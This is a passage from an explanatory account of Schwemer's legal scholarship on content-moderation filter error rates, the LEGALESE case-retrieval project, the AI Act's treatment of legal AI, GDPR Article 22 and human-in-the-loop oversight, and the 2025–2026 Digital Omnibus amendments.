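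Even these figures need context, as one of Schwemer's examples shows. He imagined bots that post millions of obvious copies, all of which the filter removes. Adding a million such copies to the illustration lowers the overall error rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent and raises precision from 16 to about 95 per cent, although the filter still removes the same 49,500 lawful uploads.

Schwemer therefore argued that filters should be judged by the number of wrong decisions as well as the percentage, and by how much harm each kind of error does. Over-removal may be tolerable for child sexual abuse material, where missing an item does grave and irreversible harm. It is harder to defend for copyright, because money can usually compensate the owner. He proposed no maximum error rate, and a single limit would fit badly with this argument.

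Above all, he wanted the law to treat the quality of the first decision as a separate aim. Complaints and transparency reports come too late to prevent an error, and many users never complain. If one in twenty of the people affected in the illustration complained, the qualified staff that Article 20 requires would see 2,475 of the 49,500 mistakes. Schwemer suggested estimating the rest from random samples of decisions, and involving people before a removal as well as after it. When YouTube relied more on software during the COVID-19 pandemic, it acknowledged removing more videos that might not break its rules.

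One objection to Schwemer's model is that many cases have no clear right answer. Two competent judges can disagree about whether a video is a parody, which makes it unclear how to classify the filter's decision. Schwemer called his model an oversimplification and accepted that some cases need experts or even a court. As an intermediate measure, he suggested that platforms make uncertain uploads less visible until an expert has decided. Clearer copyright rules would also reduce the number of uncertain cases, but he left that subject aside.

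This answers only part of the objection. His model works well for clear cases, such as a public-domain recording or a complete pirated film, and errors in those cases are worth counting even if nobody can count the others. In disputed cases, however, a random sample would measure how often the filter disagrees with a particular reviewer, so a fair audit would also need to report how often reviewers disagree with each other. Reduced visibility also does harm, because a parody of this week's news may have no audience left by the time the expert approves it.

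### Does copyright make filters more biased?

If fingerprinting cannot recognise parody, platforms may turn to machine learning, which picks up patterns from many examples but can also pick up their errors and biases. A system trained mostly on English-language parody, for instance, might often miss parody in Estonian. Thomas Margoni, Quintais and Schwemer call this carry-over "algorithmic propagation" and have examined whether the law makes it worse.

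They suspect that property rights in data can contribute to bias. Copyright can restrict who may copy the films, songs and texts that a system learns from. A developer may then use whatever is cheap or already licensed, even if it is unrepresentative, and outsiders may be unable to obtain the same material to test the system. The mechanism is plausible, but the work is a legal analysis and does not measure bias in any actual filter.

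In a two-part blog post in 2022, Margoni, Quintais and Schwemer first asked whether property rights in data increase bias. Their later chapter, *Algorithmic propagation* (2026), has a broader subtitle, on how the "data-platform regulatory framework" may increase bias. The broader scope makes sense because copyright is only one of the laws involved. Article 17 requires platforms to leave parody alone but does not specify how to build a system that can recognise it, and Schwemer and colleagues had already warned that prescribing the result might not be enough. The AI Act's standards for training data do not cover copyright filters.

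### Generative AI and agents

Since 2025 Schwemer has given several talks on what AI-generated material means for platform law. BI Norwegian Business School lists one on "Synthetic content moderation" at the World Intellectual Property Organization in 2025, and one in 2026 on generative AI and the DSA's systemic risk framework for the largest platforms. In another 2026 talk, at a symposium on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), he asked whether EU platform law is a poor fit after the "agentic turn".

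The DSA defines content moderation as action against material "provided by recipients of the service", meaning its users. That definition fits a video someone uploads to YouTube, even one made by AI. It fits a chatbot's answer much less well, because the user supplies a question and the company's system writes the reply. When an AI agent posts or buys things on other websites, it can be unclear who the user is.

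## What does he argue about AI in legal decisions and human control of it?

In courts and public offices, a program normally finds or suggests something and an official decides. Schwemer has worked on this arrangement since 2020, when he joined an attempt to build such a program. On large platforms, by contrast, software usually removes posts by itself, and a person looks only if someone complains.

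### LEGALESE

The LEGALESE project ran from September 2020 to September 2024 with 7.5 million kroner from Innovation Fund Denmark. It aimed to build a search tool that would show caseworkers how their authority had decided similar past cases. The law professor Henrik Palmer Olsen led the project. Schwemer and the computer scientist Anders Søgaard were co-leaders, and Schwemer led the part on bias and regulation. Their public partner was Ankestyrelsen, the Danish board that hears appeals against municipalities' welfare decisions. The launch announcement, DNRF's *Henrik Palmer Olsen, from iCourts, at the forefront*, names the publisher and IT company Schultz as the commercial partner, but the project page, University of Copenhagen's *LEGALESE*, names the IT company KMD, whose software the caseworkers eventually tested.

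The team chose a rule that entitles families with a seriously disabled or ill child to "necessary additional expenses". The board decides about 800 appeals under it each year, on expenses ranging from therapy to special food or furniture. In *Applying NLP to Support Legal Decision-making in Administrative Appeal Boards*, Olsen, Højmark-Bertelsen and Schwemer argued against fully automating these decisions. Danish authorities must treat like cases alike, but they must also assess each family's situation individually, and a fixed formula would violate that second duty. The tool would therefore only find earlier cases.

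The system compared a new case with about 10,000 old ones by converting documents into lists of numbers, which were similar for texts with similar content. The first language model could process at most 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Many documents were three or four times longer, so the team had to pick out the most informative passages. The team also chose not to display the outcomes of the earlier cases directly, because it feared automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This was a modest safeguard, since the caseworker could still open the whole file.

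The final report, *Automatiseret fremfinding af tidligere administrative afgørelser ved hjælp af store sprogmodeller*, describes three rounds of tests. In the first, four caseworkers tried the tool on 60 cases and found the matches more or less arbitrary. Many came from the same municipality as the new case, though the municipality is legally irrelevant. For the second round, the team removed place names and left out the families' complaints, which ranged from a few lines to 20 pages. The team also replaced the language model with TF-IDF, an old method that treats texts as similar if they share rare words. The matches clearly improved. A newer language model did about as well in the third round.

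Even then, caseworkers rated the tool's usefulness between 0 and 0.5, apparently on a scale up to 1, and it found good matches mostly in easy cases where they needed little help. The report concluded that no model had consistently found legally relevant decisions and that the board could not use the system. Its main explanation is that files with similar wording are not necessarily legally similar. Two files may both concern special food, for example, but the answer depends on each child's illness and on what other families ordinarily buy. The team also could not train a model on the board's own decisions, because they contain sensitive personal data.

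The report is frank about the failure, but it is weak evidence about current technology because its models date from 2018 to 2023. It acknowledges that ChatGPT and its successors had overtaken them. A 2026 model can process a whole case file together with the board's guidelines.

During the project, Schwemer, Søgaard and four others also published FairLex (2022), a benchmark for testing whether language models treat groups differently when they process legal texts. It used court cases from the Council of Europe, the United States, Switzerland and China. Accuracy often varied with attributes such as gender, region or language, and none of the training methods they tried reliably removed the differences. The models tested are now obsolete, and none of the cases were Danish.

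### Which legal software is high-risk?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, while LEGALESE was under way. *Legal AI Systems in the EU's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) examined what the proposal would mean for software that lawyers and courts use. Schwemer wrote it with Letizia Tomada, a legal scholar, and Tommaso Pasini, a computer scientist, both at Copenhagen, who also worked on FairLex.

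The draft defined AI by a list of techniques that included statistics, search methods and handwritten logical rules. The three struggled to think of a program it would not cover. But most of the draft's duties applied only to high-risk systems, and the only high-risk use it listed for courts was helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to the facts.

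One of their examples is a case-law search tool that a company sells to law firms and that a judge also uses. Whether the tool is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the company defines in its instructions and advertising. If the company markets the tool only to law firms, the judge's use probably does not make it high-risk, even though the judge could miss an important precedent just as easily as with a tool made for courts.

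If the company also advertises to courts, the result depends on how one reads the list. Read literally, the word "and" means that a system must do everything listed to be high-risk. A search tool does not establish facts or apply the law to them, so it falls outside the category, and Schwemer and colleagues wondered whether any existing product would qualify. A purposive reading considers why the draft included the category, which was to address bias, errors and opacity that could threaten a fair trial. A search engine that ranks certain precedents too low can affect a judgment without applying any law, so they suggested that it could be high-risk on this reading.

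The final Act of 2024 leaves the disagreement open, because point 8 of Annex III keeps the same "and". The point now also covers alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, which the three thought the draft probably left out. Article 25 reduces the problem with marketing by giving the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A court that adopts a law firm's tool for judging might therefore become responsible for it. But Article 6 now exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, including some that perform only a preparatory task, and the recitals give searching and indexing files as examples. A company selling a search tool will probably rely on that exemption, which makes the narrow result more likely in practice.

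Another entry on the list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. It is similarly unclear whether LEGALESE would fall under that entry, because a tool that finds old decisions arguably doesn't evaluate anyone.

Schwemer and colleagues also doubted that developers could meet the draft's requirement for training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Language models learn from billions of words in many languages, and nobody can check them all. Even Wikipedia, which people write and edit by hand, contains errors and bias. Schwemer and his colleagues suggested testing whether a system's outputs are biased, as well as or instead of regulating its data. The final Article 10 still regulates the data, but its standard is more realistic. It requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible",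 free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

Their most important observation was that the draft did not clearly require an organisation using a high-risk system to have someone oversee it. Article 14 required only that providers design such systems so that people could oversee them. The organisation had to follow the provider's instructions, but these might not require oversight in enough detail. The final Act largely closes this gap. Article 14 is still a design duty, but Article 26 requires deployers, the Act's term for users, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 also now expects overseers to "properly" understand a system's relevant limits, not "fully" as in the draft.

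The 2021 paper did not cover enforcement. Schwemer covered part of it in 2024 with Tobias Mahler and Peter Davis, in a chapter on Article 79 for an article-by-article commentary on the Act. Under Article 79, a national authority that has good reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to correct or withdraw it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission normally have three months to object.

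### When is a recommendation a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, national law and explicit consent. The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid this rule simply by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

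In *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, Davis and Schwemer (2023) tried to close this loophole by asking where in a process the decision takes place. Suppose software gives a loan applicant a low score and a bank employee then refuses the loan. Davis and Schwemer argued that the score can itself be a separate, earlier decision that is fully automated. Under the conventional view, the only decision is the employee's.

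The GDPR does not define "decision", but they pointed out that under its recitals the term may include a "measure". They also relied on the law's purpose, arguing that it would be absurd if a company could escape Article 22 by adding a person whose involvement makes no difference. One objection is that their reading makes the word "solely" meaningless. They replied that Article 22 covers only the automated step, not the employee's decision that follows it.

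Davis and Schwemer thought their reading also had the advantage of avoiding a vague test in guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, which requires human involvement to be "meaningful". They thought that requirement had no basis in the text. Their own test is how seriously the automated step affects the person. This does not fully avoid the old test, because measuring the score's effect means finding out how much weight the employee gave it, which is much the same as asking whether the employee's involvement was meaningful.

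In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), the judgment also settled that Article 22 is in principle a prohibition, so people need not invoke it themselves. The ruling supports Davis and Schwemer's main point, but they had drawn on the opinion of the Court's Advocate General, who had already proposed the same result for credit scores.

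They used LEGALESE as their example of a tool that might fall under Article 22. The argument for applying the article is weaker than for a credit score, because a list of earlier decisions contains no assessment of the applicant. Article 22 could still apply if caseworkers habitually followed the closest match. Olsen and colleagues had considered it an advantage that caseworkers could copy wording from an earlier decision into a new one.

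### A warm body in the loop

Both the AI Act and the GDPR rely on a person who does more than sign off on a decision. In their 2025 Verfassungsblog post *A Warm Body in the Loop*, Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, a public law scholar at the University of Helsinki, asked what that person actually contributes.

They start by observing that the EU's main protection against automation is a human in the loop, a person who takes some part in an otherwise automated process. They identify four versions. The AI Act provides for *oversight*, in which a person monitors a system and can stop it. The GDPR provides for *intervention*, in which a person steps in when an automated decision goes wrong. The DSA provides for *review* of complaints about removed content. Some laws set *limits on automation* by reserving tasks for people or banning certain systems.

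They then argue that a person's presence may be only symbolic. Overseers can approve results they do not understand, and Article 14 of the AI Act seems to assume they have almost superhuman abilities to monitor, interpret and intervene. The GDPR does not make clear why a person's intervention makes a decision legitimate. Reviewing a complaint comes too late to prevent a wrong removal, as Schwemer had argued before.

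Schwemer and Koivisto see an unexamined "human exceptionalism" behind these rules. Legislators trust people more than machines because human mistakes are familiar. Schwemer and Koivisto warn that this can protect bad practices merely because humans carry them out, and lead legislators to overlook automation that would do better. They want researchers to test when a person's involvement helps and what expertise it requires. They mention decision quality and error rates, from Schwemer's work on content moderation, as a possible benchmark, but leave open whether the point of human involvement is "something else entirely".

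The American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish six roles for a human in the loop. The person may correct errors, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, be accountable for it, or help people deal with the system. The sixth role, which they call the "warm body", is to preserve human jobs. Schwemer and Koivisto use the term "warm body" more broadly, for someone whose presence adds little.

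Error rates measure only the first role. Even if software decided claims for disability expenses with fewer mistakes than Ankestyrelsen's caseworkers, a mother whose claim it refused might still want someone to hear her account and take responsibility for the refusal. Many of these cases also depend on discretion, so it would be hard to agree on what counts as an error.

The case for having a person review each decision is weaker in content moderation. Error rates are a reasonable main benchmark for deleting comments, but a poor one for welfare or court decisions. Griffin and Stallman (2024), in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement*, doubt that a badly paid moderator's quick glance at a post protects anyone's dignity. Like Schwemer, they would have people review samples of decisions and individually consider serious measures such as closing an account.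 They argue that the DSA allows this because it requires staff to supervise the complaint system, not to examine every complaint, but Schwemer and Koivisto read it as requiring a human case handler at the complaint stage.

In the post, Schwemer and Koivisto propose that the EU consolidate the scattered rules by clearly defining oversight, intervention and review. Laws for particular sectors could then use those definitions. They think this could happen before anyone settles when humans should be involved. They concede that better definitions may not be enough, because the deeper difficulty may be that modern law struggles to regulate non-human entities without human intermediaries.

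In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person whose contribution is needed to produce a decision from a person who can correct a process that otherwise runs by itself. A caseworker who must sign every refusal is in the first group, even if signing is routine, while a supervisor who can halt the system is in the second. They place the oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act in the second group, whereas people commonly read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring the first. Common definitions would therefore be useful, but a single standard for all human involvement would not.

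### The Digital Omnibus

Schwemer and Koivisto wrote as the Commission was preparing to simplify EU technology law. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included separate amendments to the AI Act and to data law. One of the data proposals would reword Article 22 of the GDPR to confirm that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could make that decision. The Commission also opened the Digital Fitness Check, a wider review of the EU's digital rules. According to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, businesses used the review to complain about fragmentation and overlapping obligations.

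In 2026, Schwemer and nine co-authors, including Mahler, Samson Esayas and Malcolm Langford, responded with *The Oslo Submission on the Digital Omnibus and the Digital Fitness Check*. For the same year, BI Norwegian Business School also lists his article "The EU is changing the AI Act" (title translated) in the Norwegian business newspaper Dagens Næringsliv, and a lecture on whether the Omnibus was a "fast track" to simplification.

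For high-risk AI, the amendments to the AI Act have so far mainly caused a delay. They took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply. Those duties, which cover courts and welfare authorities, now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a court that uses a high-risk system has no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to automated decisions about people.

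The amendments also leave the rules on human involvement spread across the AI Act, the GDPR and the DSA, without the consolidation that Schwemer and Koivisto suggested. A critic who considers the AI Act too demanding was disappointed for other reasons, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

Norway takes part in the EU's single market without being a member, and it needs its own legislation to apply the AI Act. That law was not yet in place in August 2026, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). The government opened a consultation on the EU's amendments on 30 October. In its consultation paper, the government attributes the EU's delay to technical standards, guidance and national supervision taking longer than expected (Teige, *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, 2026).
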